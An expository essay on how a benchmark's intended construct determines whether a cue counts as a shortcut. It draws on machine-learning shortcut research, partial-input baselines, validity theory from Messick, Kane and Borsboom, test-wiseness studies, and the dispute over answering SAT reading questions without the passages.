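# How the Intended Construct of a Benchmark Determines What Counts as a Shortcut

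## What makes a cue a shortcut rather than legitimate evidence?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or problems, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Each question, together with any accompanying material and the answer scored as correct, is an item. Exams for people have the same parts, and both are used to draw conclusions about a much broader ability from a score on a few hundred items. Testers call that ability the construct. The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines it as the concept or characteristic that a test "is designed to measure".

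*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, distinguishes the phenomenon (or construct) a benchmark is meant to measure, the task that stands in for it, the metric that turns answers into a number, and the claim. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is the share of answers that match the key exactly. The claim is whatever someone concludes from the score about a model's mathematical reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports that claim.

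A cue is any information that helps a test-taker pick the right answer, such as a sentence in a passage, a remembered fact, or the odd length of one option. A cue is a shortcut if using it raises the score without exercising the construct the benchmark is meant to measure. One therefore cannot classify a cue without knowing what the score should be evidence of.

In a construct statement, a test's authors tell the people who use the scores what the test measures, for example how well pupils understand short news reports. In a task instruction, they tell the test-taker what to do and which sources to use, for example "Read the passage and answer the question." Neither can be inferred from the other. That instruction would suit a reading test and a trial of a news assistant equally well.

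### One item under three constructs

Suppose a test item opens with a short news passage saying that Equatorial Guinea has moved its capital from Malabo, on an island, to Ciudad de la Paz, a new city on the mainland. It then asks which of four cities is the country's capital, and the answer key gives Ciudad de la Paz. The passage is invented, but according to Gobierno de Guinea Ecuatorial's *El Primer Ministro coordina los últimos preparativos para el traslado* (2026), the ministries were about to move to Ciudad de la Paz as the new administrative capital.

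A test-taker who already knows about the move can pick the right city from memory and earn the same mark as one who has never heard of it and finds the city in the passage.

| Construct | Right answer from prior knowledge, passage unused | Right answer from the passage, no prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Legitimate: recall is the ability in question | Shortcut: the item supplies the fact it should test |
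| Reading of the passage | Shortcut: the mark requires no reading | Legitimate |
| Useful assistance | Legitimate if the user wants the correct city; a failure if the user wants to know what the article supports | Legitimate if the article is reliable |

This problem has been harder to solve in reading tests than in tests of factual knowledge, because an examiner can remove the passage but can't erase what the test-taker already remembers.

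The row for useful assistance needs to specify what the user wants the answer for, because that affects whether an answer from memory is useful. Most people who paste in an article and ask for the capital want the right city and don't care where the answer came from. But a fact-checker who pastes in the same article may want to know whether it supports a particular sentence, and a true answer from memory doesn't help with that.

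A model whose training data predate the capital's move may answer Malabo. That is an error under all three constructs but not a shortcut under any of them, because the answer is marked wrong. Such errors can also make the item look safer than it is, since test-takers with current knowledge can still answer correctly from memory. When a benchmark requires world knowledge but should not measure it, Bean and colleagues advise testing that knowledge separately first, to identify models that fail because they lack a fact. The same check, which here means asking for the capital before showing the passage, also identifies models that would succeed because they already know it.

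### What "intended" leaves open

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use. Later definitions in machine learning build on this one. The paper reaches its definition by narrowing the set of all possible decision rules. Some rules fit the training data, and some of those also work on new test data from the same source. Within this last group, shortcuts fail on data that differ systematically from the training set, while the intended solution still works.

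"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives the example of a small network trained to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have passed an ordinary test by using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes.

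Nothing in the training pictures favours shape, but nearly everyone expects it to be the right rule, so the word "intended" causes no trouble here. Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder" and, for complex problems, mostly impossible to formalise. Different people may use the capital item for different purposes. Its author may intend a reading test, a company may reuse it to check an assistant, and a third party may quote the score as evidence of general knowledge.

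Requiring a shortcut to fail on new data doesn't settle whether a cue is a shortcut either. Recalling current facts works on almost any accurate news passage, but fails on passages about invented countries or about changes more recent than the test-taker's knowledge. The purpose of the score determines which of these passages are the relevant new data.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines shortcuts more formally. It starts from the set of input features available for a task, F_input, and marks off a subset, F_relevant, that matters for solving the task as intended. A correlation between the target and any feature outside F_relevant is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on such a correlation. This definition usefully separates a fact about the data from a fact about the model. But the mathematics doesn't determine which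 features belong in F_relevant; that depends on the aim of the task. In the paper's running example, a classifier that sorts landbirds from waterbirds by the background of the photograph is taking a shortcut if the aim is to classify by the bird's features. If the aim is to classify by habitat, the background is relevant and the bird's features become the spurious cue.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, looked at how researchers make this judgment in practice. In 287 papers they found four grounds for calling a correlation spurious, often more than one in the same paper:

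- it will not generalise to new data (126 papers)
- it is irrelevant to the task (104)
- it is socially or ethically harmful (80)
- a human would not use it (53)

Only 12 papers relied on the statistical definition, which treats a shortcut as a correlation without causation. The four grounds lead to different conclusions about the capital item. Recalling a current fact generalises fairly well, people do it constantly, and it doesn't seem to harm anyone. The only remaining objection is that recall is irrelevant to what the item tests, which is true only if the item is meant to test reading.

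The intention may be recorded in a construct statement, the task instruction, the answer key, or nowhere. Bell and Wang observe that researchers typically investigate spurious correlations only when a test set has exposed a failure, which suggests that some expectations are written down only after a model has violated them. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), on science benchmarks, objects to correct solutions that bypass the "targeted" reasoning capability through search, enumeration, guessing, or picking an answer first and checking it afterwards. An engineer who only needs the number, however, might be happy with enumeration. "Targeted" plays the same role there as "intended" did in 2020, so the newer term does not remove the difficulty.

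### Withholding part of the input

The usual way to look for shortcuts is to measure a partial-input baseline, which is the score test-takers reach when the tester removes part of each item. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) gives the procedure for trained models. The tester chooses which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a new model from scratch on the cut training examples, and tests it on the cut test set. With people, or with a general-purpose model that needs no special training, the tester can give them the questions without the passages.

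The result can be interpreted only by comparing it with the chance level, the score that blind guessing would produce, which is 25% with four options and no pattern in the key. If one answer is correct more often than the others, always choosing it does better, and that higher score is the right comparison. Suppose 60% of test-takers pick Ciudad de la Paz without seeing the passage, and that everyone who doesn't know the answer guesses evenly. Then the share k who know it satisfies k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.60, so k is about 0.47. Testers would call this item passage-independent because people answer it above chance without the passage.

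If the same people then get the passage back and 90% answer correctly, the passage must have made a difference to about 30 in every 100. We can't tell from the two scores how the other 60 got their answers. They may all have found the answer in the passage, they may all have skipped the passage, or some may have read it and merely confirmed what they already knew. Removing the passage makes people rely on memory, so it can't show what they do when they can also use the passage.

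Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models ignore context when they could answer without it. They studied natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. On SNLI, a large dataset for this task, a model trained on the hypotheses alone reached 70% accuracy, against 91% for a model given both sentences. They then took examples that a partial-input model or a simple word-matching model had answered correctly, and rewrote the context so that the right label changed. For the hypothesis that a little girl was riding her ox in a desert, they changed the setting in the premise from a lush green field to the Sahara. Over 600 edited examples from two datasets, the full-input model's accuracy was above 70% for every type of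 label change except "neither" to "supports", where it was 42%. The model was therefore mostly using the premise, even on examples that could originally be answered without it.

That result does not carry over to every dataset. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated a similar test on ten datasets by swapping one part of an item, such as the premise, for the same part of a randomly chosen item. A model that uses the premise should then stop predicting any relation between the sentences. How much models relied on the remaining part varied mainly with the dataset. Adding worked examples to GPT-3's prompt raised its accuracy but made it less sensitive to the swap, so a rise in accuracy may not mean that a model is using the input better.

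A dataset can contain shortcuts even when a hypothesis-only baseline performs at chance. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI in which each hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, and the premise is just the label word. A model that sees only hypotheses cannot beat chance on it, even though a model that also sees the premises can score perfectly without any inference. The real SNLI has subtler shortcuts that involve the premise. Adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%.

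Current models add a further complication because they can sometimes reconstruct what the tester removed. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave models only the answer options of multiple-choice items. GPT-5 still got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Some of the written reasoning used obvious giveaways, as when one model chose a car engine because the other three options belonged in a kitchen. But often the models worked out what the missing question probably was and answered that. When they did this on ARC, the guessed question matched the original in meaning for 83% of the items they got right and 9% of those they got wrong. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer. Still, inferring a hidden question and solving it takes a good deal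 of the science knowledge that the test should measure.

*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed multiple-choice items, provides similar evidence. Models score much higher on items they can also answer from the options alone, but slightly lower on items the toolkit flags as having shortcuts, so the two groups of items are evidently not the same.

### Predictive, used, undermining

People often confuse three questions about a cue: whether it is predictive, whether the test-taker used it, and whether using it undermines the claim based on the score.

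Partial-input baselines measure whether a cue predicts the correct answers. Once the items and their answer key are fixed, the result does not depend on what the test is for. A model that scores 60% without the passage gets the same score whether the test is meant to measure knowledge or reading.

Correct answers alone cannot establish whether a test-taker used the cue. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons* (2026) makes this point about language models that sort texts into categories for social scientists. Agreement with the right category can't show whether a model read the text for the construct or used a shortcut that mimics such a reading. Finding out requires an intervention, such as editing the premises, as above, or using a passage that puts the capital in some third city.

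Only the question of whether a cue undermines a claim depends on the construct. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) separates claims about a criterion, which one can observe directly, from claims about a construct, which one has to infer. How a system got its answers doesn't change the truth of "The system answered 15 of 20 olympiad problems correctly," but it can undermine the claim that "The system reasons about mathematics like a human expert." The further a claim goes beyond the score, the more it matters how the system got its answers, and the more room there is for what testers call construct-irrelevant variance, differences in scores that come from something other than the construct.

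A cue can predict the facts accurately and still be invalid evidence for a task, as Wang and Song (2026) show in *When the Text Is Silent*. They asked three commercial models to label people's occupation, age and country from short texts, using only what each text stated or clearly implied. Some texts carried the names of 995 famous people, and identical texts carried made-up names. When a text contradicted the facts about the famous person, no model ever gave the remembered label. When a text left the facts out, one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, supplied the remembered occupation 17 percentage points more often for famous names than for made-up ones. Because only the names differed, this gap shows that the model used them. Of the unsupported labels, 98.6% were true of the famous person, so nearly all would have passed a check against an encyclopedia. They were still invalid, because the task defined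 each label as a property of the text.

The passage about the moved capital conflicts with memory only if the test-taker still believes the capital is Malabo, and none of the three models fell back on memory in cases of conflict. If the test-taker already knows about the move, a correct answer could have come from either the passage or memory. To detect answers from memory, a reading test would also need a version of the passage that mentions Equatorial Guinea but leaves out the capital, with "cannot be determined" as a fifth option.

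## How do educational testers decide which routes to an answer are legitimate?

Educational testers faced this question long before language models took exams. They first decide what a score should mean, then ask whether a particular way of earning marks fits that meaning. They have no general list of permitted and forbidden cues.

The best-known account of how to decide which routes to an answer are legitimate comes from Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, a large American testing organisation. He set it out in a 1989 handbook chapter and more briefly in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). The 1995 paper defines validity as an overall judgment of how far evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they take based on them. Under this definition, validity is a property of what the scores mean, so the same exam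 can support one conclusion but not another.

### Tests that are too narrow or too broad

Messick names two threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct, as a driving test would if it took place entirely in a car park. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when a test is too broad and also measures things outside the construct. He holds that every assessment has both. For example, a history exam of multiple-choice questions about dates doesn't test whether students can weigh sources, and it rewards those who are good at multiple choice.

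Shortcuts are mainly a problem of construct-irrelevant variance, but they can be easier to find in a test that covers too little of the construct. If a reading test asks only for facts that the passage states outright, pupils can often answer by matching words in the question to words in the passage. Adding questions that require an inference covers more of the construct and makes word matching less useful.

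Messick divides irrelevant variance into irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness. A science exam written in convoluted prose is irrelevantly difficult for poor readers, whose scores then understate what they know about science. Irrelevant easiness raises scores. His examples are extraneous clues in the wording of an item, a reading passage that some readers already know well, and a sight-reading piece that some performers have practised. A single feature can have both effects. A passage about cricket is easier for people who play the game and harder for people who have never seen a match.

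A change of purpose can also make an irrelevant skill relevant. Messick considers a test of subject knowledge that demands a lot of reading but is used only to predict performance in a role that requires both. Reading skill then helps the prediction and is a legitimate source of marks. It becomes irrelevant again if someone describes the same scores as measures of subject knowledge.

### Redefining the construct

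The argument is easier to follow with a score broken into parts. Let X be a test-taker's score, C the part that comes from the construct, I the part that comes from something irrelevant but stable, and E random error, such as a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep:

X = C + I + E

If error is unrelated to the other two parts, the variance of the scores, which measures how widely they are spread, is

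Var(X) = Var(C) + Var(I) + 2Cov(C, I) + Var(E)

The covariance, Cov(C, I), is positive if people who are stronger in the construct tend to gain more from the irrelevant source. It is negative if people who are weaker in the construct tend to gain more, and the irrelevant source can then reduce the spread of scores.

Messick's own example of a disputed boundary comes from mathematics. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might well be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge. But the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, in its 1989 standards, described a broader construct, mathematical power, which includes both. Suppose a written exam awards marks for mathematical knowledge, with a variance of 49, and for clear explanation, with a variance of 16. The covariance between the two is 7 and the error variance is 21. These invented numbers give a total of 100, which divides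 up differently under the two constructs:

| Source of variance | Construct: mathematical knowledge | Construct: mathematical power |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | 49 | 79 |
| Irrelevant | 16 | 0 |
| Twice the covariance | 14 | 0 |
| Error | 21 | 21 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The 79 in the last column is the sum of 49, 16 and 14. No pupil's score has changed, but clear explanation now counts as part of the construct instead of the irrelevant part. The correlation between the scores and the construct rises from 0.80 to 0.89.

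What an exam is meant to measure can change which pupil should rank higher. Suppose one pupil earns 50 marks for knowledge and 8 for explanation, another earns 46 and 14, and luck adds nothing to either score. The second pupil scores higher, 60 to 58. That ranking is correct if the exam is meant to measure mathematical power, but the first pupil should rank higher if it is meant to measure mathematical knowledge.

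Checking whether the scores are consistent would not show which reading is correct, because reliability, the share of the variance that isn't random error, is 0.79 in both columns. Pupils who explain themselves well will do so again on the next exam, so a source of marks can be stable and still irrelevant. The share of the variance that comes from mathematical knowledge is either 49% or 63%, depending on whether one credits the shared 14 points to knowledge.

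Testers need to justify widening a construct to excuse a cue. Messick calls the boundary "a tricky and contentious issue" and says that it depends on how compelling the evidence and arguments are for including the extra skill. Once the skill is included, it is no longer irrelevant to the construct, but the test must cover it adequately. If explanation is an essential part of mathematical power, an exam on which it contributes so much less than knowledge may well underrepresent mathematical power.

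The variance formula describes only differences between test-takers, so it can miss errors in measuring how much each of them can do. If an obvious clue gives everybody five extra marks, Var(I) is zero because the clue creates no differences, even though every score is five marks too high. The clue wouldn't change the ranking, but it could make it wrong to say that a pupil has mastered 80% of the material.

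Simple addition also fails when either of two routes is enough to earn the mark. In the item about Equatorial Guinea's capital, a test-taker can find the answer in the passage or remember it. Suppose a good reader has an 80% chance of finding it and a weak reader 40%, while each has an independent 50% chance of knowing it already. Ignoring guesses, their chances of a correct answer are

good reader: 1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.90

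weak reader: 1 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.70

Prior knowledge narrows the gap between the two readers from 40 percentage points to 20. They are equally likely to know the capital, so the knowledge doesn't favour either of them, but it still makes the item worse at telling them apart.

### Test-wiseness

The irrelevant source that testers have discussed most is test-wiseness, skill in using features of the test itself to gain marks. The standard analysis, Millman, Bishop and Ebel's *An Analysis of Test-Wiseness* (1965), treats it as logically independent of knowledge of the subject. The paper divides test-wise strategies into two groups. Those that work regardless of who wrote the test are managing time, avoiding careless errors, guessing when it is likely to gain marks, and reasoning deductively about the options. Those that depend on the particular test or its author are working out what the examiner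 has in mind and using cues the examiner left by accident.

These strategies don't all threaten a score in the same way. A pupil who runs out of time with ten easy questions left gets a score that understates what they know, so teaching that pupil to manage time makes the score more accurate. Using accidental cues earns marks for knowledge that the pupil lacks. Typical cues of this kind are:

- **Length.** The correct option is longer than the others, because the author added qualifications to make it strictly true.
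- **Grammar.** The question ends in "an", and only one option begins with a vowel.
- **Overlap.** If "under 10" is true then "under 20" is true as well, so "under 10" can't be the only correct option.
- **Convergence.** The options are 5 mg daily, 5 mg weekly, 10 mg daily and 50 mg monthly. An author who builds wrong options by altering the right one will tend to produce this pattern around 5 mg daily.
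- **Repetition.** A distinctive word from the question appears again in the correct option only.
- **Give-aways.** Another question in the same test states the answer.

*Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) describes an attempt to measure this skill directly. Each of its two test forms had 24 items, four for each of six cues, including length, convergence and give-aways. Thirty-nine entering medical students averaged 64.1% on one form and 65.7% on the other. Blind guessing on items with three or more options would average at most one third. The students' scores had standard deviations of about 14 percentage points, and scores on the two forms correlated at 0.68, as one would expect if test-wiseness is a fairly stable skill that varies from person to person.

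This result may overstate how much test-wiseness adds to an ordinary exam score, because the items contained deliberate cues and the students had presumably taken a lot of exams. The benefit on a real exam depends on how many of the questions a student can't otherwise answer are flawed. On an exam of 100 four-option questions, a student who knows 60 answers and guesses the rest has an expected score of 70. If 20 of the 40 unknown questions contain a usable cue, and the student gets 65% of those right, the expected score rises to 78. With only four such questions, it would be 71.6. Careful editing of the items can therefore remove most of the advantage, even if students remain just as test-wise.

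### Three accounts of validity

Testers disagree about what validity is, and this affects how they would judge a cue. Three American professional associations jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the closest thing the field has to an official position. The 1999 edition, as quoted in *Validity Evidence for Assessments* (Lane, 2023), defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of scores "entailed by proposed uses of tests". *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity* points out that the 2014 edition also treats both interpretation and use as central.

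The 2014 edition also sets out five sources of evidence: the content of the test, the processes by which people respond, the internal structure of the scores, their relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing. Evidence about response processes bears most directly on shortcuts. If a publisher interprets a reading score as showing how well pupils understand unfamiliar texts, evidence that some pupils answered from memory counts against that interpretation.

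This approach works less well when the people who use a score interpret it differently from the test's designers. *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity* criticizes most discussion for focusing on the interpretations that developers intend. A school might treat a reading score as a sign of general academic promise. Prior knowledge is arguably good evidence of that, so the cue would support the school's interpretation even though it undermines the publisher's.

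Michael Kane, another theorist of testing, objected that the *Standards* gave too little help in choosing which evidence to collect. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) counted 25 standards in the validity chapter of the 1985 edition, 16 of them about evidence that scores agree with some outside criterion. Such evidence can easily miss a shortcut. Well-informed pupils tend to get good grades later, so a reading test that they answer from what they already know might predict grades very well.

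Kane's remedy is to write out the reasoning that leads from the score to the conclusion or decision, which he calls the interpretive argument. The tester then looks for its weakest assumptions and collects the evidence that bears on those. The interpretation is valid to the extent that the whole argument is plausible. In Brennan (2013), in *Commentary on “Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores”*, the inferences in Kane's scheme are scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision rules. For a reading test they might run as follows:

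1. Scoring: the pupil chose the option in the answer key, so the pupil gets the mark.
2. Generalization: the pupil would get a similar score on other items of the same kind.
3. Extrapolation: the pupil can understand unfamiliar texts outside the test.
4. Decision: the pupil should join the advanced reading class.

An answer from memory doesn't undermine the first step, and it may not undermine the second if the other items also use passages about well-known facts. The third step fails, because remembering a familiar fact is poor evidence that someone can understand an unfamiliar text. Testers can therefore use Kane's method to identify which step a cue undermines and what evidence to look for. The argument assumes that pupils need the passage, and researchers have tested this assumption by giving people SAT reading questions without the passages.

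The last step needs its own support. Kane later argues that validating an interpretation does not validate a use based on it, and that rejecting a use need not undermine the interpretation. A test could measure reading accurately and still be a bad way to choose pupils for the class, for instance if the class requires a lot of writing.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, define validity much more narrowly. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. How people use the scores and how well they justify their interpretations are separate matters. One attraction of this view is that correlation alone isn't enough for measurement, so bathroom scales don't measure height even though taller people tend to be heavier.

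On this definition, an alternative route to the answer does not usually make a test invalid. In the calculation above, good readers still did better than weak readers when both might know the capital. Differences in reading caused differences in the scores, so the item measures reading, though less sensitively than it should, and it also measures knowledge of capitals. A test can be valid for several attributes at once, and the tester still has to decide which one to call the target. The test is invalid for reading only if reading makes no difference to the scores, as would happen if everyone answered from memory.

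That may seem a strange verdict on a badly contaminated test, and it leaves most of the test's faults to be described by other concepts, such as bias and precision. I think Messick and Kane's graded judgments are more useful to a practical tester, since almost any reading test will meet the causal criterion to some small extent. But the causal view makes it harder to justify redefining a construct. An exam can measure mathematical power only if mathematical power is a real attribute that affects scores. If it is only a convenient name for the sum of two skills, the exam produces an index of them, much as an index of social status might combine income and education. Whether or not such an index is useful, creating it doesn't show that explanation was already part of a single mathematical ability.

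The three accounts are closer on what to investigate than on what to call the result. Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to study the processes through which the attribute affects the scores. Messick thought that studying directly how people reach their answers might give the most illuminating evidence of all, and suggested asking them to think aloud during trials of a test. If a pupil says "I knew that already", that is relevant evidence on any of these accounts.

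### Is any cue always irrelevant?

Even test-wiseness, the most likely candidate for a source of marks that nobody could want, can be what a test is meant to measure. The 1985 test for health science students was a test of test-wiseness, so it should have rewarded choosing the longest option, and a student who happened to know the medical answer would have contaminated the result.

That counterexample doesn't settle much, because one can invent the construct "skill in using this cue" for any cue. It's more useful to ask whether someone testing an ordinary subject could have a good reason to let the cue count. A medical school might say that it only wants to predict its students' exam results. If the correct options on its own exams are also overlong, test-wise applicants will do better on them, and Messick's remarks about prediction would make the cue relevant. But the school would then be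 selecting people partly for their ability to exploit its editing mistakes. If it wants to conclude anything about applicants' medical knowledge, the length of an option is irrelevant, since an editor can shorten the option without changing any medical fact.

Elimination is harder to classify. Millman, Bishop and Ebel list it under deductive reasoning, but what a person needs to know to rule out an option varies. A chemistry student who rejects three compounds because they are not acids is using chemistry. Someone who rejects "under 10" because "under 20" would then also be correct is reasoning validly, but needs to know only that the test allows one correct answer. Someone who rejects the short options is relying on a guess about the author's habits.

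The chemistry student's route is legitimate if the test is meant to measure whether students can apply what they know to a set of possibilities. A correct answer reached this way is weaker evidence that the student could name the acid unprompted. Partial knowledge makes this problem common. A student who can rule out only two of four options and guesses between the rest has a 50% chance of a full mark, compared with 25% for someone who knows nothing.

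Even a student who uses relevant knowledge to rule out wrong answers relies on a guarantee, usually absent outside tests, that one of the listed answers is correct. A doctor may also reach a diagnosis by ruling out alternatives, but has no guarantee that the patient has one of four listed diseases. Test writers can remove the guarantee by making "none of these" the correct answer to some of the questions. A student who has ruled out three diseases must then still decide whether the evidence supports the fourth.

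## What does it show when people answer reading questions without the passage?

A reading score is good evidence of reading only if people need the passage to answer the questions. Researchers have been checking this since the 1930s, usually by giving people the questions and answer options without the passage. In most of these studies, people did better than they would have by guessing. Testers disagree about how much this matters, but it matters a lot to anyone who uses such a test to find out whether a particular person has trouble reading.

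### The first studies

*Passage Dependence of Multiple-Choice Items in Reading Comprehension* (Liang, 2019), a review of this research, traces the comparison with chance to a 1964 study by Preston. Preston gave 128 college freshmen 30 comprehension questions, each with five options, without the passages. The students averaged 8.34 marks, while guessing would earn 6 on average. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know an answer, they knew about three of the 30.

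In Tuinman's much larger study of 1973–74, 9,451 pupils in grades 4 to 6 took five major reading tests, with and without the passages. Without the passages, average scores ranged from 32% to 50%, compared with 25% expected by chance. By the same rough calculation, pupils could answer between 9% and 33% of the questions without the passage or lucky guesses. The fourth graders did best on the passage-independent items, although they presumably knew the least.

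Tuinman also proposed a way to grade single items. An earlier index, by Pyrczak, compared the no-passage score with chance, and Tuinman objected that it ignored how people did when they had the passage. The revised passage dependence index is

PDI = 1 − (p_out / p_in)

where p_out is the share of people who answer correctly without the passage and p_in the share who do so with it. An item that 45% of people get right without the passage and 90% with it has an index of 0.5, and a higher value means that the passage matters more.

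The index isn't corrected for guessing, so it can mislead on hard items. Suppose nobody can work out a four-option item without the passage, so 25% get it right by luck, and only 40% get it right with the passage. Its index is 0.375, lower than that of the item above, even though people can't beat chance without reading. This may have affected a 1977 study in which Scherich and Hanna gave the Nelson Reading Skills Test to about 1,600 pupils and found low values. According to Liang, Scherich and Hanna thought the items were hard for the pupils, who did no better with the passages.

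The result also depends on who takes the test. In *On the Theory and Measurement of Reading Comprehension*, Royer and Cunningham (1978) describe 17 secretaries and other staff at a reading research centre who answered, without seeing the passages, a test meant for roughly fifth-grade pupils. The staff averaged 33 out of 45. Royer and Cunningham acknowledge that the test was not meant for adults, but the case is a useful warning about tests whose takers vary widely in what they know.

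### The dispute over the SAT

*Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT* (Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues, 1990) reports two experiments with 197 college students, using questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. One of them, as Liang describes it, involved 61 undergraduates and compared three conditions: with passages, without passages, and without passages after 15 minutes of coaching. In all three, students scored well above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The coaching made no significant difference, perhaps because it was so short.

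Katz and colleagues also found that students with higher verbal SAT scores tended to do better without the passages. Items that were hard without the passage also tended to be hard on the real exam, as measured by equated delta, an index of item difficulty that allows for differences between groups of test-takers. The researchers concluded that the reading task substantially measures factors unrelated to reading comprehension.

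The above-chance scores show that the questions, the options and the students' memories contain useful information, but not that students rely on it when they have the passage. The correlation with verbal SAT scores doesn't show that either. A student with a large vocabulary would probably do well on both the verbal SAT and the test without passages, even if they read every passage carefully during the real exam. "Unrelated to reading comprehension" is therefore a stronger conclusion than the data support, since the same ability may help people both to interpret a passage and to answer questions without one.

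Roy Freedle and Irene Kostin of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produced the SAT, replied in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?* (1994). They tried to predict each item's difficulty from 65 variables, 46 describing the passage and 19 describing the question. The passage variables sometimes explained more than half of the variance in difficulty, and the question variables explained little.

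*An Improved Measure Of Reading Skill*, a later account by Sorrells and Britton, adds that some variables measured the overlap between passage and item, such as words that an answer option shares with the text. Seven of the eight significant predictors described either the passage or this overlap. Freedle and Kostin accepted that students can answer many items without the passage, but thought students were unlikely to do so in a real exam.

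Their result is some evidence that students use the passages, because features of a text that nobody reads shouldn't affect how hard the questions are. There are three reasons not to lean on it too heavily:

- A student who picks the option that repeats a phrase from the passage has used the passage, but may not have understood it.
- The passage variables had more chances to succeed. If none of the 65 had any real effect, separate tests at the usual 5% threshold would still pick out about two passage variables and one question variable.
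- Passages and questions resemble each other. A dense passage about philosophy tends to come with dense questions about philosophy, so its features could predict difficulty even for people who never saw it.

In their rejoinder, *The SAT Reading Task in Question* (1995), Katz and Lautenschlager stressed the high correlation between performance with and without the passages. Sorrells and Britton report that the two also looked at how plausible the options were, and found that students without the passage chose the correct option more often than any other on more than 60% of the items. If all five options had been equally attractive, that would have happened on only about 20%. This is a real weakness in the items, though perhaps a modest one in many cases, because an option is the most popular even if only 30% of students choose it and the other four get 17.5% each.

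Freedle and Kostin then argued that the experiment itself creates much of the effect. In *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test* (1996), they showed that people guess better without the passage when there are more questions about it, because they can pool information across the set. More questions also raised the correlation between an item's scores with and without the passage. They explained this by a search for thematic coherence, in which people try to build a consistent picture of what the text is about whether or not they can see it. That would account for the correlation even if everyone reads the passage in a real exam. It also implies that the exam partly rewards a skill people can use on the questions alone.

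In the last study from Georgia, *The Contribution of Passage and No-Passage Factors to Item Performance*, Katz and Lautenschlager (2001) ran a new regression. They separated the influences of passages and questions experimentally, instead of sorting variables into the two groups by assumption. No-passage factors accounted for up to three quarters of the systematic variance in item difficulty, and more than half of the total variance. This design handles the resemblance between passages and questions much better than the 1994 analysis did.

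Even so, the regressions on both sides explain why some items are harder than others, but colleges use the scores to compare students. Suppose half of the items on a test have implausible wrong options, which raise every student's chance of answering them correctly by 30 percentage points. The options would then explain most of the differences in difficulty, but the students' ranking could still depend entirely on how well they read.

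Freedle and Kostin had suggested checking more directly whether high scorers end up with a coherent understanding of the text. Sorrells and Britton came close to doing this. They had 347 Air Force recruits read 16 passages, half of them from the SAT, and take both multiple-choice questions and a test of how they related the main concepts to each other. They scored the second test by comparing the recruits' answers with those of experts who had read the same passages. The two kinds of test measured very similar things, which favours Freedle and Kostin. But a recruit who already knew the subject could also have related the concepts as an expert would, and both tests predicted subject knowledge.

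### How people manage without the passage

In *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, ETS researchers Powers and Wilson (1993) gave verbally able students at eight secondary schools questions written for the revised SAT of 1994, without the passages. Afterwards, the students filled in a questionnaire about their strategies. They most often reported choosing answers that were consistent with the other questions, and reconstructing the main theme of the missing passage from the whole set of questions and options. These two strategies were also the most likely to lead to correct answers.

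Suppose one question asks why the villagers at first welcomed the dam, and another asks which loss the engineers failed to foresee. A third asks whether the author's attitude to the project is enthusiastic, indifferent, amused or regretful. A student who has never heard of the dam can tell from the first two questions that "regretful" is the best guess, so editing the third question's options wouldn't remove the clue.

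Viadero (1994) reported the numbers in a news article in *Testing Column*. Powers and Wilson compared 350 high school juniors who had no passages with 10,000 students who had taken the questions normally in trials. The juniors beat chance but did worse than the students with passages, by as much as 21 percentage points on some items. Since Powers and Wilson chose verbally able students, the comparison may understate how much the passages helped. Half the participants thought skipping the passages might be worthwhile if time was short, but most advised reading them.

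In the journal version of the study, *Answering the New SAT Reading-Comprehension Questions Without the Passages*, Powers and Leung (1995) called the many other strategies "less construct-relevant", which implies that reconstructing a theme has something to do with reading. Powers (1995) treated the exercise as a test of verbal reasoning in its own right in *Performance by Gender on an Unconventional Verbal Reasoning Task*, a reanalysis that found few differences between male and female students.

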